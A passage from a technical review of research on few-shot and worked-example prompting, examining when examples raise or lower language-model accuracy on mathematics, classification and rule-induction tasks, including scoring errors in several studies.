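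A model can also fail because the right task was missing from its training, unlike in the riddle, where the right task was available but the examples outweighed it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, studied this by training GPT-2-type transformers from scratch on mathematical functions. Each prompt listed inputs with their outputs, followed by a new input whose output the model had to predict. They trained one model only on linear functions, one only on quadratic functions and one only on small neural networks.

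The error was close to zero on new functions of the type used in training. On other types, the models behaved as if they were fitting the type they were trained on. For instance, the error of the model trained on linear functions, when tested on quadratic functions, approached that of an ordinary linear model fitted to the same examples. More examples don't fix this, because no straight line can match a quadratic curve. For example, the points (−2, 4), (−1, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 4) lie on the curve y = x², and the straight line that fits them best is flat at 2.5. A model that can only fit lines would predict 2.5 at x = 3, where the right answer is 9.

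A transformer trained on all three types of function did about as well on four unfamiliar functions as the best of the three transformers trained on only one type. Wang and colleagues prove, for a simplified mixture of linear tasks, that the prediction shifts towards training functions that have low error on the examples and whose usual inputs resemble those in the prompt. This shift helps when one of the training functions is nearly right. The experiment doesn't show that giving examples is worse than giving none, because a model can't predict an arbitrary function without seeing any of its values.

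More varied training helps up to a point. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) cites a 2023 finding by Raventós and colleagues that the ability to learn unseen tasks from examples depends on the diversity of the training tasks. But when Wang and colleagues increased the variety within one type of function, their models did not learn to handle other types.

Wang and colleagues also ran small checks on Llama-3-8B, a model trained on ordinary text. In one, the examples paired words with ten labels according to a random mathematical rule. Accuracy stayed close to the 10% expected from guessing, although a GPT-2 model trained on this kind of problem could solve it. In another, the model had to produce an answer, such as an antonym, with its letters reversed. It tended to reverse the word in the question instead, so "hot" would become "toh" rather than "dloc". They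 suggest that the examples led the model to this similar task because reversing a given word is more common in training data.

### One example, then a decline

*Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?* (Yin and Wang, 2025) describes a task in which examples are necessary but more of them can lower accuracy. The data are chains of letters with numerical values. If B is always A + 1 and C is always B + 2, a chain might read A = 100, B = 101, C = 103. The training data contained only short pieces of each chain, mixed with irrelevant letters, and the test required the models to write out the whole chain.

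Without examples, the models computed the values correctly when given the preceding steps, but almost never produced the letters in the right order. A single worked example supplied the order and raised accuracy sharply, to nearly 100% in favourable settings. This required training pieces at least about 0.3 times as long as the test chain. In some settings, adding more examples lowered accuracy.

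Yin and Wang propose that the first example already contains all the information about the order. Each further example only adds another chain longer than any in training, which makes the prompt as a whole less familiar. To check this, they tested each model on chains of different lengths in four settings where accuracy had fallen. Adding examples did not lower accuracy for chains close to the training length, but it did as the chains grew longer. This decline was from the peak at one example. Accuracy with no examples was so low that adding examples could hardly have reduced it.

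The riddle calculation doesn't account for this kind of harm, because here every example comes from the right task. Xie and colleagues found something similar in one of their synthetic settings, where a few examples lowered accuracy below the zero-shot level and adding more restored it. They suspect that the prompt's unnatural structure initially interfered with the model's predictions. Yin and Wang's explanation implies instead that the damage grows with more examples, so neither result gives a general rule for how many to use.

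### Predictions for real models

The evidence that large language models follow Bayes' rule is mixed. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models sequences generated by 40 hidden Markov models. A linear function of the models' internal activity could recover the probabilities that an ideal Bayesian observer would assign to the hidden states, with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99 (1 would be a perfect fit). Interventions on the activity that encodes these probabilities indicated that the models use them in their predictions. Yet *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when updating their beliefs in a range of scenarios. The two results are compatible because a model may track the statistics of a random sequence well and still be bad at weighing evidence in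 words, which is arguably closer to what a riddle requires.

If real models behave roughly as the theory describes, each added example of the usual riddle should lower accuracy on the altered one, and making the alteration more prominent should restore it. The two effects should also add in log-odds. In the toy case, each example shifts the log-odds by ln 4, or about 1.4, and the altered wording shifts them by 2.3 in the other direction. An experimenter could test this by varying the number of examples and the prominence of the alteration separately on any model that reports answer probabilities. Some findings already fit the general picture. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) describes correct examples that lower accuracy by shifting the context a model infers, and *From Harm to Help* (2025) describes reasoning models that copy steps from worked examples that merely resemble the question.

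The theory does not fit Gomez Wannaz's results with unrelated guides well. An example that is equally likely under both readings of a riddle has a factor of 1, so random examples should have made no difference. The theory could explain the results if such examples point to a broader task, such as "give a short answer from memory", which competes with careful reasoning. But nobody can list the tasks that a large model has learned or measure their starting probabilities. With enough freedom to choose them, a researcher can make the theory fit almost any result afterwards, so it is more useful for designing new experiments than for explaining old ones.

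Experimenters using small synthetic transformers know exactly which tasks were in training. For the same reason, these models can't show how often a question put to a commercial model falls outside its training, or how strongly an ordinary example favours one reading over another. Model size also affects the results. In Xie and colleagues' tests, a 16-layer transformer learned from examples somewhat better than a 12-layer one (85% against 81%), although the two predicted held-out text equally well. Yin and Wang saw a broadly similar but less stable pattern in models of up to 774 million parameters, and they caution that their conclusions may not apply directly to models trained on natural language. None of these synthetic models was a reasoning model, which might detect the compartments partway through its chain of thought and change its approach, a possibility that the riddle calculation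 doesn't account for.

These theories also leave out efficiency. They describe how many examples a model needs to identify the task, but not how many tokens it writes before it answers. A model that is sure of the task might consider fewer alternatives and so write less, but testing this separate hypothesis requires measuring output length.

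## Worked examples compared with a plain instruction

In 2022, text-davinci-002 scored 8 points higher on GSM8K with eight worked examples than with a plain step-by-step instruction. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on newer models in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* and found that worked examples no longer had an advantage, except with weak or old models. The theory that examples act as evidence of what the task is gives some reason to expect this, because a clear instruction followed by a word problem leaves little doubt about what to do. Other kinds of task leave more doubt, and results on them vary widely.

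### The scoring error in GSM8K

Cheng and colleagues compared an instruction alone with the same instruction plus examples. The instruction told the model to reason step by step and put its final answer inside \boxed{}, a typesetting command that draws a frame. They tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, LLaMA3 and Gemma2 families, along with Ministral-8B and two older models, LLaMA2-7B and Qwen-7B, none of which is a reasoning model. The test problems were the 1,319 in GSM8K and 5,000 from MATH, a set of high-school competition problems.

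The evaluation software, OpenCompass, ignored the box and took the last number in the output as the answer. In one case, a model boxed the correct answer, 6, but OpenCompass extracted 12 because that number came later. The examples happened to prevent this error. Each one ended with "So the answer is" and a boxed number, so a model that copied this ending put its answer last.

Under the original scoring, models did better with the eight examples than without them. When Cheng and colleagues changed the scoring program to read the box, accuracy without examples rose above that of every other setting. But they had corrected only the scores without examples, so this comparison may exaggerate the benefit of leaving the examples out. In later experiments, they corrected the scores both with and without examples. For most models, accuracy with eight examples was then similar to or lower than accuracy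 with the instruction alone on both test sets.

### Masked and scrambled examples

To find out which part of an example mattered, Cheng and colleagues masked the question with "xxx", then the worked steps as well, and finally the closing phrase too. GSM8K accuracy fell at each stage, and with everything masked it was the same as without examples. They conclude that examples mainly convey the answer format. The decline alone can't establish this, because this test used the original scoring, and masking the steps could have removed useful reasoning as well as a format to copy. The conclusion depends on the corrected comparison, in which the complete examples gave most models no advantage.

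In another experiment, the researchers damaged only the solutions in the examples, by replacing half the tokens, shuffling all the words or replacing every word. Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters mostly did about as well as they did with intact solutions.

Adding examples changed whether LLaMA3.1-8B answered correctly on 183 GSM8K questions, or 14% of the test, but changed the total number of errors by only one. The model got 91 questions wrong both with and without examples, 92 wrong only without them and 91 wrong only with them. These results, reported by Cheng and colleagues, seem to contradict their inference that strong models tend to ignore the examples. However, an unrelated text of the same length might have changed just as many answers, and the study has no such control.

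Because 183 answers changed between right and wrong, the difference in accuracy has a standard error of √183 ÷ 1,319, or about 1 percentage point. So for this model, the result is compatible with a gain or loss of up to 2 points.

As further evidence, Cheng and colleagues plotted attention weights, which indicate how much the model draws on each earlier token as it writes. The weights on the examples were low. But low weights on each token of a long passage can still add up to a substantial total, and attention weights don't directly measure influence on the answer.

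### Better examples and weaker models

Cheng and colleagues tried seven ways of selecting examples from the training problems, and none gave a consistent gain over the instruction alone. The simplest were to pick at random, to pick the problems most similar to the question, and to pick those with the most solution steps. The other four, Fast-VoteK, DPP, MMR and EXPLORA, look for diverse or complementary sets. These results suggest that a poor choice of the eight examples was not the problem.

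Changing the number of examples made little difference either. On GSM8K, the best combinations beat the instruction by about 0.2 points, which is two or three questions. On MATH, nearly every combination did worse than the instruction. Solutions written by a stronger model, Qwen2.5-Max, generally worked better than the standard ones. Using six of them raised Qwen2.5-72B above its MATH score without examples, but in most cases the gain was small or nonexistent. Long solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did not consistently beat the instruction.

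LLaMA3.2-1B, LLaMA2-7B and Qwen-7B did improve clearly with examples under the corrected scoring. Since the program could now read their answers with or without examples, this gain must come from better reasoning. Model size doesn't explain which models improved, because the newer Qwen2.5-1.5B did best without examples while the older 7-billion-parameter models did better with them. Cheng and colleagues suggest that newer models were trained on so many worked solutions that a few more in the prompt add nothing. They didn't test this, but it fits the 2022 result for text-davinci-002.

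Cheng and colleagues don't report answer lengths, so their study provides little evidence about efficiency. They do mention that examples could lead Ministral-8B to copy oversimplified reasoning. This resembles the suspected trade-off, but it occurred on familiar problems.

### Classification

The answer to a mathematics problem follows from the question through several steps, whatever examples the prompt contains. In classification, the model chooses a label from a short list, and the right choice can depend on a convention. For instance, whoever labelled the data partly decides whether a news story about a software company's profits belongs under Business or Science/Technology. Examples can show the model such a convention, but they can also bias it towards the labels that happen to appear in them.

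Studies of classification often report an F1 score instead of accuracy. For a single category, it combines precision, the share of the model's uses of a label that are correct, with recall, the share of the category's real members that the model finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose 60 articles are about business, and the model labels 50 articles as Business, 40 of them correctly. Precision is 80% (40 of 50), recall is 67% (40 of 60), and F1 is 73 on a scale of 0 to 100. The macro-averaged F1 is the mean of the F1 scores for all categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. If 90 of 100 tweets are sincere, a model that never answers "sarcastic" has an accuracy of 90% but a macro-averaged F1 of only 47.

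*TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026) compared prompts with four examples and prompts with none on five classification tasks, using GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-8B. Each model had to give the label either directly or after step-by-step reasoning. Both models can reason at length, but a limit of 512 tokens per answer left little room for it. The table gives the macro-averaged F1 of Qwen3-8B.

| Task | Direct, no examples | Direct, four examples | Step by step, no examples | Step by step, four examples |
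|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 78.3 | 86.0 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| Question types | 81.8 | 78.3 | 76.0 | 85.9 |
| Film-review sentiment | 92.9 | 93.8 | 90.6 | 92.8 |
| Irony | 44.0 | 60.7 | 66.1 | 78.2 |
| Sarcasm | 32.0 | 42.3 | 53.0 | 63.1 |

The four gains of more than 10 points are all on irony and sarcasm. On these two tasks, the step-by-step instruction alone helped more than four examples did, and combining them helped most. In Cheng and colleagues' work on mathematics, by contrast, examples added nothing to the same kind of instruction. However, across all five tasks, the instruction increased Qwen3-8B's total token use by about 72%, whereas the four example tweets add relatively few input tokens.

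When asked for a direct answer without examples, Qwen3-8B labelled only 32% of the tweets correctly for sarcasm, which is worse than guessing between two labels. Four examples raised this to 44%, still worse than guessing. A plausible explanation is that the model called far too many tweets sarcastic and the examples partly corrected this.

Examples raised GPT-5.2's scores by 0.7 to 3.2 points on every task, with or without step-by-step reasoning. Chance alone is unlikely to explain gains in all ten comparisons, although they come from only five sets of questions. Examples therefore still helped the stronger model, but by a smaller amount. Guo and colleagues don't say whether the examples included reasoning, so the effect of worked steps can't be separated from that of labelled cases.

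### When more examples lower the score

In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) varied the number of examples on 200 news articles from AG News, the collection Guo and colleagues used for news topics. Each example was an article with its category, and the prompt asked for only the category name, without reasoning. The table gives the macro-averaged F1.

| Model | 0 examples | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
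|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 88.6 | 89.6 | 92.2 | 91.7 | 89.8 | 91.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.5 | 82.5 | 87.5 | 87.1 | 89.1 | 89.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.5 | 86.5 | 86.6 | 84.2 | 83.5 | 55.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87.7 | 69.5 | 82.0 | 70.4 | 74.6 | 69.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.7 | 75.7 | 63.5 | 71.5 | 78.5 | 78.1 |

The small gains for Gemini and GPT-4o-mini are not statistically significant. The gain for Llama 3.1 8B and the losses for Llama 3.3 70B are far too large to be sampling error. Dwivedi and Soni suggest, without having tested it, that a few examples disrupted the 70B model's sound initial judgement and prompted it to deliberate, and that more examples then partly restored the short-answer format.

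A simpler explanation is that fewer than four examples can't show all four categories. The model may have favoured the labels it saw, which would fit the partial recovery at five and eight examples. This wouldn't explain why Llama 4 Scout did no better with eight examples than with one. There was also only one set of examples for each number, so a poor result with two examples could be due to the number of examples or to the particular pair used.

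Scoring is another possible cause. Dwivedi and Soni's first scoring program found no label in 76% of the 70B model's outputs with five examples, which gave an F1 of 25.6. A revised program raised this to 78.5. Their account of the error is puzzling, because the original program, as printed, would have found the label in the output they quote as a failure. That output is also about 25 tokens long, although they limited answers to 20. The revised program accepts the first category name it finds in a longer output, so an answer that mentions "world leaders" before giving the label Business would count as World. Such scoring errors could explain some of the remaining loss.

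The large improvement of Llama 3.1 8B also depends on the baseline. Guo and colleagues measured an F1 of 80.9 for the same model on AG News articles with no examples, compared with 52.5 here. Both prompts asked for only a label. From the higher baseline, two examples would add about 6 points instead of 34. The two studies used different articles and settings, but the gap suggests that the first example mostly fixed a problem with one particular prompt.

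### What a detailed instruction can replace

An instruction can also contain too little detail for a fair comparison. Guo and colleagues' basic prompt listed the labels without defining them, so the examples may have served as definitions. Srivastava, Golechha and colleagues (2024) studied this substitution two years earlier in *NICE*. They started with a prompt that had no instruction, then added a definition of the task, the list of labels and finally the meaning of each label. At each step, they measured how much the choice of examples mattered.

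Their measure sorts the available examples into groups by similarity to the question and records the model's score with random examples from each group. Then:

NICE = average score over the groups ÷ highest score of any group

If three groups give scores of 60, 70 and 80, the value is 70 ÷ 80, or about 0.88. A value near 1 means carefully chosen examples are hardly better than random ones. The measure never includes a prompt without examples, so such a value doesn't show that examples are unnecessary.

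On TREC, the question-type task that Guo and colleagues also used, the value rose from 0.52 with no instruction to 0.98 with a detailed one. With a detailed instruction, examples with wrong labels gave the same accuracy as correctly labelled ones on most tasks, so the model must have been linking questions to labels using something other than the examples. The change on TREC was unusually large. Four of the other five classification and question-answering tasks started at 0.95 or higher, leaving little for the instruction to replace.

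Results differed on tasks with a specialised output format. On MTOP, where a model converts a request into a formal structure, the value rose only from 0.29 to 0.38. On Break, where a model splits a question into a formal series of steps, the value fell from 0.43 to 0.20. Well-chosen examples beat a detailed instruction with random examples on both tasks. A formal notation is hard to describe completely in a few sentences, and a similar solved case may contain exactly the structure that the new answer needs.

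### When only the examples contain the rule

Some prompts deliberately leave out the rule. If the examples turn 2, 5, 7 into 7, 5, 2 and 4, 9, 1 into 1, 9, 4, the model has to work out that it should reverse the list. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of CoT*, tested 16 models on nine benchmarks of this type, including number lists, coloured grids and invented languages. The models either answered at once or reasoned in writing first. In both cases they saw the same examples, which contained no reasoning.

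Direct answers were more accurate than answers with written reasoning by 5.1 percentage points on average (about 30% versus 25%). Two reasoning methods that were more elaborate did even worse. On the two benchmarks where Zheng and colleagues could vary the number of examples, the advantage of answering directly grew as they went from 3 examples to 15. These results show that asking for written reasoning can reduce the benefit a model gets from its examples. They don't show that examples are harmful, since the tasks are impossible without them.

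One possible reason is that the written reasoning puts distance between the examples and the answer. Zheng and colleagues tested this by having six models recite Shakespeare's sonnets or count down from a number before answering. Accuracy generally fell as this filler grew from about 150 tokens to 1,200. But on two benchmarks, the filler lowered accuracy less than real reasoning did, even when the filler was longer, so distance can't be the whole explanation.

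They then had the models write their reasoning first and put it in a new prompt, followed by the examples and the question. The model had to answer this prompt immediately. Accuracy was much higher than with reasoning in its usual place but still lower than with no reasoning, probably because the reasoning often stated the wrong rule.

A separate test supports this. On number lists and an invented language called MiniSCAN, models were worse at working out a rule than at applying one they were given. They also often answered correctly after stating a wrong rule. On MiniSCAN, they both worked out the rule and applied it correctly in only 5.3% of cases, yet got 16.7% of answers right when reasoning in writing. Zheng and colleagues attribute the difference to pattern recognition that bypasses the written steps.

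Early reasoning models didn't overcome the problem. On three of the benchmarks, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 26.8%, while Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 28.4% by answering directly, using about a twelfth as many tokens. All these models date from early 2025 or before, so the results may differ with current ones.

### When to include examples

Examples are worth the extra tokens when they contain something the model needs and can't get from the instruction or its training. This may be a rule, as in MiniSCAN, a notation, as in MTOP, or a method of solving problems that an older model such as LLaMA2-7B hasn't learned well. When only the form of the answer is missing, a sentence describing that form and a scoring program that can read it should work as well with fewer tokens. Most of the models that Cheng and colleagues tested on mathematics seem to have been missing only the form.

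Harm from examples is harder to predict. The largest loss, for Llama 3.3 70B, may be due as much to the particular examples as to the use of examples in general. A developer can test for harm or benefit with three prompts: the instruction alone, the instruction with examples whose solutions are masked, and the instruction with complete examples. If only the complete examples raise accuracy, their solutions are useful. If the masked examples raise it just as much, the benefit comes from the format or the sample questions. If both lower accuracy, the instruction alone may be the better choice, though ideally the developer would first repeat the test with a different set of examples.

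These studies cannot show whether examples make a model brittle, because their examples and test questions were of the same kind. They measure the effect on familiar problems but not on unfamiliar ones, which D also requires.

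## Worked examples given to reasoning models

In January 2025, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download, and advised users not to give it examples. The paper *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades its performance" and recommends describing the problem directly and specifying the answer's format.

R1's developers gave no figures to support their claim that worked examples hurt the model. In their notes on testing, they say only that examples "may hurt" it, and that they removed the examples from three standard tests. They kept the three examples in another test, DROP, and R1 scored higher on it than any other model in the comparison. This doesn't show whether the examples helped, because there is no score for R1 on DROP without them.

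The warning against giving reasoning models worked examples is plausible, because a five-line textbook solution may show a model a worse method than its own. Cheng and colleagues found that most ordinary models gained nothing from worked examples in mathematics. Two studies from 2025 reached opposite conclusions about whether worked examples make reasoning models less accurate.

### Closely matched examples that lowered accuracy

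The usual examples may be too crude for newer models. *From Harm to Help* tested this with long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, including its checks and corrections. For each test question, a search program picked the most similar questions from a collection of 114,000 solved problems and put them in the prompt with their solutions.

The researchers tested three small Qwen3 models and two distilled versions of R1, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. A distilled model is trained to imitate the output of a larger one, so these two had already learned from solutions in R1's style. The test questions came from AIME 2025, an American high-school mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Accuracy fell for every model on both tests.

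| Test | Change with one example | Change with three examples |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | about 6–16% lower | up to 35% lower |
| GPQA Diamond | 1–5% lower | 4–8% lower |

AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points and a small drop for one model is weak evidence. The consistent direction across five models is stronger evidence. The scores without examples also look sound, since the paper's distilled models with 7 and 14 billion parameters scored 51.3% and 59.5% on GPQA Diamond, close to the 49.1% and 59.1% that DeepSeek published.

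The experiment does not control for prompt length. On competition problems from 2024, R1 wrote an average of 8,793 reasoning tokens per problem. If the retrieved solutions were about that long, three of them would add more than 25,000 tokens to the prompt. Earlier work cited by Rodionov and colleagues found that long prompts can lower accuracy even when the model can retrieve everything it needs from them, so part of the loss here may be due to the length of the examples rather than their content.

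### Copied steps and missed strategies

The researchers identify two ways an example can mislead a reasoning model, and illustrate each with one case. In the first, which they call "semantic misleading", the model mistakes a similar-looking problem for the same problem and copies its steps.

In their case, the target problem concerns eight-digit numbers that use each of the digits 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. The retrieved example also used the digits 1 to 8, but asked for two four-digit numbers with the smallest possible difference. Its solution split the digits into two groups that each add up to about 18. The model then claimed that the target number's digits add up to 18 in the odd positions and 18 in the even positions. According to the researchers, this ignores that divisibility by 22 requires an even last digit and two sums that differ by a multiple of 11.

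But the copied claim is true. The eight digits add up to 36, so the difference between the two sums must be even. It must also be a multiple of 11, which leaves only 0 and 22. A difference of 22 would require four of the digits to add up to 7, but the smallest four add up to 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10. Both sums are therefore 18. The model may have reached this without a valid argument, and it would still count 4,608 numbers instead of 2,304 if it left out the requirement that the last digit be even. Still, the case is weaker evidence of harmful copying than the researchers suggest.

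The other failure is that the model doesn't carry over a useful strategy. Here the example concerned a rule against neighbours, and its solution turned the rule into a list of forbidden pairs, such as A–B and B–C. In the target problem, eight people choose from 16 chairs in a row so that nobody sits between two others. The same strategy would be to list every set of three consecutive chairs as forbidden. The model didn't make this list and assumed that no two people could sit side by side. That rule allows 9 ways to choose the chairs, while the correct one allows 2,907.

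The mistaken rule is the one from the example, so this could also be a case of copying. Two cases can't show how common either failure is, or whether the model would have made the same mistakes without the example.

Both targets are shifted problems, but the accuracy figures combine shifted problems with questions where the example's method works, so D can't be calculated from them.

### Using an example and then hiding it

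As a quick fix, the researchers let the model reason with one example in the prompt, then removed the example before the model gave its final answer. Accuracy was higher than with the ordinary one-example prompt but lower than with no example. This suggests that much of the loss in accuracy occurs during the reasoning.

Their full method, Insight-to-Solve, therefore keeps the example's solution out of sight while the model works on the target:

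1. The model compares the two questions and notes how they are alike and how they differ. It doesn't see the example's solution at this point.
2. It reads the solution alongside these notes and writes down which techniques should carry over.
3. It solves the target using only the question and this advice.

For the chairs, the advice might be to list every forbidden pattern, with a note that the target's rule concerns three chairs instead of two.

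The researchers count three calls to the model that involve the target question, two more than a direct answer takes. For a fair comparison, they also had the models answer three times with no example and took the most common answer.

| Model and test | One direct answer | Most common of three answers | Insight-to-Solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME 2025 | 42.0% | 46.7% | 48.0% |
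| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, AIME 2025 | 50.0% | 51.3% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AIME 2025 | 36.0% | 39.3% | 41.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GPQA Diamond | 51.3% | 53.1% | 53.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GPQA Diamond | 59.5% | 59.5% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GPQA Diamond | 39.0% | 40.1% | 40.3% |

Insight-to-Solve beat a single direct answer by 5 or 6 points on AIME for the two smaller models, but voting achieved most of that gain without any example. Insight-to-Solve beat voting by less than one problem on AIME and by 0.1 or 0.2 points on GPQA Diamond. A longer version has the model criticise and revise its reasoning up to three times. Compared with a vote among 32 answers, which uses roughly as many calls, the longer version did worse on AIME for all three models but better on GPQA Diamond for two of them.

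The number of calls is also a poor measure of compute. Voting makes three full attempts at the problem, whereas two of the three calls in Insight-to-Solve only produce notes, although one of those two takes the example's long solution as input.

GPT-4.1 gained the most on AIME, rising from 34% to 48%. It is a non-reasoning model, so the extra calls may have helped mainly by letting it work longer on each problem. The paper doesn't report GPT-4.1's score with a vote among three answers, so the example's share of the gain is unknown. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, gained 2.7 points, or less than one problem in 30.

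### A study with the opposite result

Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* that reasoning models benefit from worked examples. They tested five distilled versions of R1 and two community-built reasoning models on six sets of mathematics problems. Each model received the question alone, the question with "Let's think step by step", or the question after five short worked examples.

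In the reported results, prompting with a guide raised accuracy in 72% of comparisons overall. Accuracy rose in 33 of 42 comparisons with worked examples and in 28 of 42 with the instruction alone.

The most striking change was on AIME 2024, where the accuracy of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B rose from 10% to 43.3% with five examples. The average number of reflections per problem, meaning phrases such as "wait" or "let me verify", fell from 414 to 2.6. This looks like a large gain in both accuracy and efficiency, and the difference between 3 and 13 correct answers out of 30 is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.007).

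However, DeepSeek had published a score of 72.6% for the same model on the same competition without examples. The other distilled models show similar gaps.

| Distilled R1 model | Ge, no guide | Ge, one example | Ge, five examples | DeepSeek, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 3.3% | 13.3% | 6.7% | 28.9% |
| 7B | 6.7% | 23.3% | 20.0% | 55.5% |
| 8B | 36.7% | – | 23.3% | 50.4% |
| 14B | 6.7% | 36.7% | 33.0% | 69.7% |
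| 32B | 10.0% | 56.7% | 43.3% | 72.6% |

In Ge and colleagues' tests, no model given examples reached the score that DeepSeek reported without examples. The scores on easier problem sets look just as odd. The smallest model answered only 5.7% of GSM8K questions correctly without guidance, although DeepSeek reports that it scored 83.9% on MATH-500, which is harder.

The settings probably explain much of the gap. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Ge and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so the software always took the most probable token, a method called greedy decoding. DeepSeek's developers found that greedy decoding makes reasoning models repeat themselves more often. They instead sampled tokens at random, using probabilities adjusted by a temperature of 0.6, and averaged results over 64 answers per AIME problem. OpenCompass' *Tutorial for Evaluating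 Reasoning Models* also recommends random sampling to reduce repetition, and several runs on small test sets. Ge and colleagues and DeepSeek both allowed up to 32,768 tokens per AIME answer, so the token limit can't explain the difference there. It may matter on GSM8K, where Ge and colleagues allowed only 2,048.

Repetition could also explain the hundreds of reflections. A model that repeats a 20-token sentence containing "wait" until it reaches the limit would write it about 1,600 times. If a quarter of the answers ended this way, the average would be around 400 reflections.

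On other questions, the bare prompt may have led models to reason too little. For most models, it consisted only of "Question:", the problem, and "Answer:". On MATH, many responses to this prompt contained fewer than 30 tokens of reasoning. Adding "Let's think step by step" raised the 32B model's MATH score from 42.3% to 75.6%, and five examples raised it to 79.0%, so most of the improvement needed no examples.

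The 8B model, which had the most normal baseline, didn't show the large gains seen in the others. It is based on Llama, and its prompts used the labels "User:" and "Assistant:", which look more like the start of a conversation. With no guide, it scored 36.7% on AIME 2024 and averaged only 60 reflections per problem. Five examples lowered its accuracy there to 23.3%, and on another competition set, AMC 2023, from 62.5% to 50%. These losses of four and five problems could be chance.

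A weak baseline therefore explains most of the reported gain. The examples seem to have helped models recover from a poor setup. This doesn't show that examples improve a reasoning model that is working properly.

The results offer weak evidence of the suspected trade-off between accuracy and length. With five examples, many of the correct answers on MATH had only about 100 tokens of reasoning, which Ge and colleagues attribute to the models imitating the short examples. The 32B model scored 79.0% with these examples, while DeepSeek reports 94.3% for it on MATH-500, a sample of the same problems, with long reasoning and no examples. The settings differ too much to treat this gap as a measurement of the trade-off. A proper test would run the examples with DeepSeek's settings and compare accuracy and length.

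The two studies also agree that three examples are worse than one. In Ge and colleagues' tests, the 32B model's score fell from 56.7% with one example to 30.0% with three, then rose to 43.3% with four. They conclude that one example works best, but that may depend on which examples they used, since each score comes from a single run on 30 problems.

### Up to 128 worked examples

If a second or third example does harm, a hundred might do much more. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* on MATH problems and questions about detective novels, using 16 to 128 worked examples per prompt. Prompts for the Qwen models could be up to 131,000 tokens long.

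Ordinary models often did worse as the number of examples grew, but reasoning models generally did better on mathematics. These included the full DeepSeek-R1, whose developers had warned against examples. The table gives detailed results for Qwen3-14B and GPT-5.2.

| Task and model | 16 examples | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry, Qwen3-14B | 66.2% | 65.8% | 65.1% | 73.1% |
| Geometry, GPT-5.2 | 76.0% | 74.7% | 75.4% | 75.8% |
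| Number theory, Qwen3-14B | 86.7% | 88.0% | 86.3% | 90.9% |
| Number theory, GPT-5.2 | 89.6% | 91.1% | 88.6% | 91.5% |
| Detective novels, Qwen3-14B | 76.0% | 74.0% | 70.8% | 72.7% |
| Detective novels, GPT-5.2 | 80.5% | 82.5% | 83.8% | 85.7% |

The gains are less consistent than the paper's summary suggests. Qwen3-14B improved on geometry only at 128 examples and got worse on the detective novels, while GPT-5.2 didn't improve on geometry at all. The gain on number theory is better supported, because Qwen3-14B's average score across five random orderings of a fresh set of examples rose from 86.3% with 16 examples to 91.2% with 128.

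These results don't contradict DeepSeek's warning, because the comparison starts at 16 examples, and accuracy could fall sharply with the first few and then partly recover. The geometry scores look low. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an older model of the same size as Qwen3-14B, scored 93.9% on MATH-500 with no examples. MATH-500 also covers topics other than geometry, but that seems unlikely to explain a gap of over 20 points. Chung and colleagues required an exact match with the reference answer, so their program may have rejected correct answers written in a different form. If so, some of the gain may come from examples that show the expected form.

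One of Chung and colleagues' own experiments fits this explanation. They kept every question and answer in the examples but replaced all the solutions with the solution to the first problem. With 16 examples, this made no difference to Qwen3-8B's geometry score and slightly raised Qwen3-14B's. With 128, it lowered them by 1.3 and 2.5 points, respectively. Chung and colleagues take these losses as evidence that the models learn procedures from the solutions, but the losses are about 6 and 12 problems out of 479, so they could also be chance. Qwen3-8B also still improved from 57.6% to 65.8% as the number of examples with mismatched solutions grew, a gain of 8.2 points, compared with 9.4 points with the correct solutions.

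### Similarity, style and order

The choice of examples may help explain why *From Harm to Help* found such large losses. Chung and colleagues compared the examples most similar to each question with the least similar ones. Similar examples worked better than dissimilar ones for sorting bank customers' requests into categories, but worse than both dissimilar examples and an unselected set on geometry, number theory and detective novels. This held for reasoning models and ordinary models separately.

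Similar wording is a good guide to a request's category, but not to the method a mathematics problem needs. In one geometry problem, a right-angled triangle has shorter sides of 60 and 80, and a line from the right-angled corner meets the longest side at a right angle. The solution uses the triangle's area or a pair of similar triangles. The matching example also contained right-angled triangles, but its solution relied on 60-degree angles to halve one length after another, which doesn't work here. The search program in *From Harm to Help* also selected examples by the similarity of the questions, so its results may overstate the harm from worked examples in general.

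Examples also worked better when the model had written them itself. Given 128 number theory examples, Qwen3-14B averaged 94.4% when they used its own solutions and 91.2% when they used the solutions supplied with the problems. Chung and colleagues used the model's first attempt at each problem, whether or not it was right. They suggest that a model can more easily follow solutions in its own style. That explanation doesn't fit well with the losses in *From Harm to Help*, where distilled models trained on R1's style were shown R1's solutions. Similar questions or long prompts might account for those losses, but no experiment has varied style, similarity and length separately.

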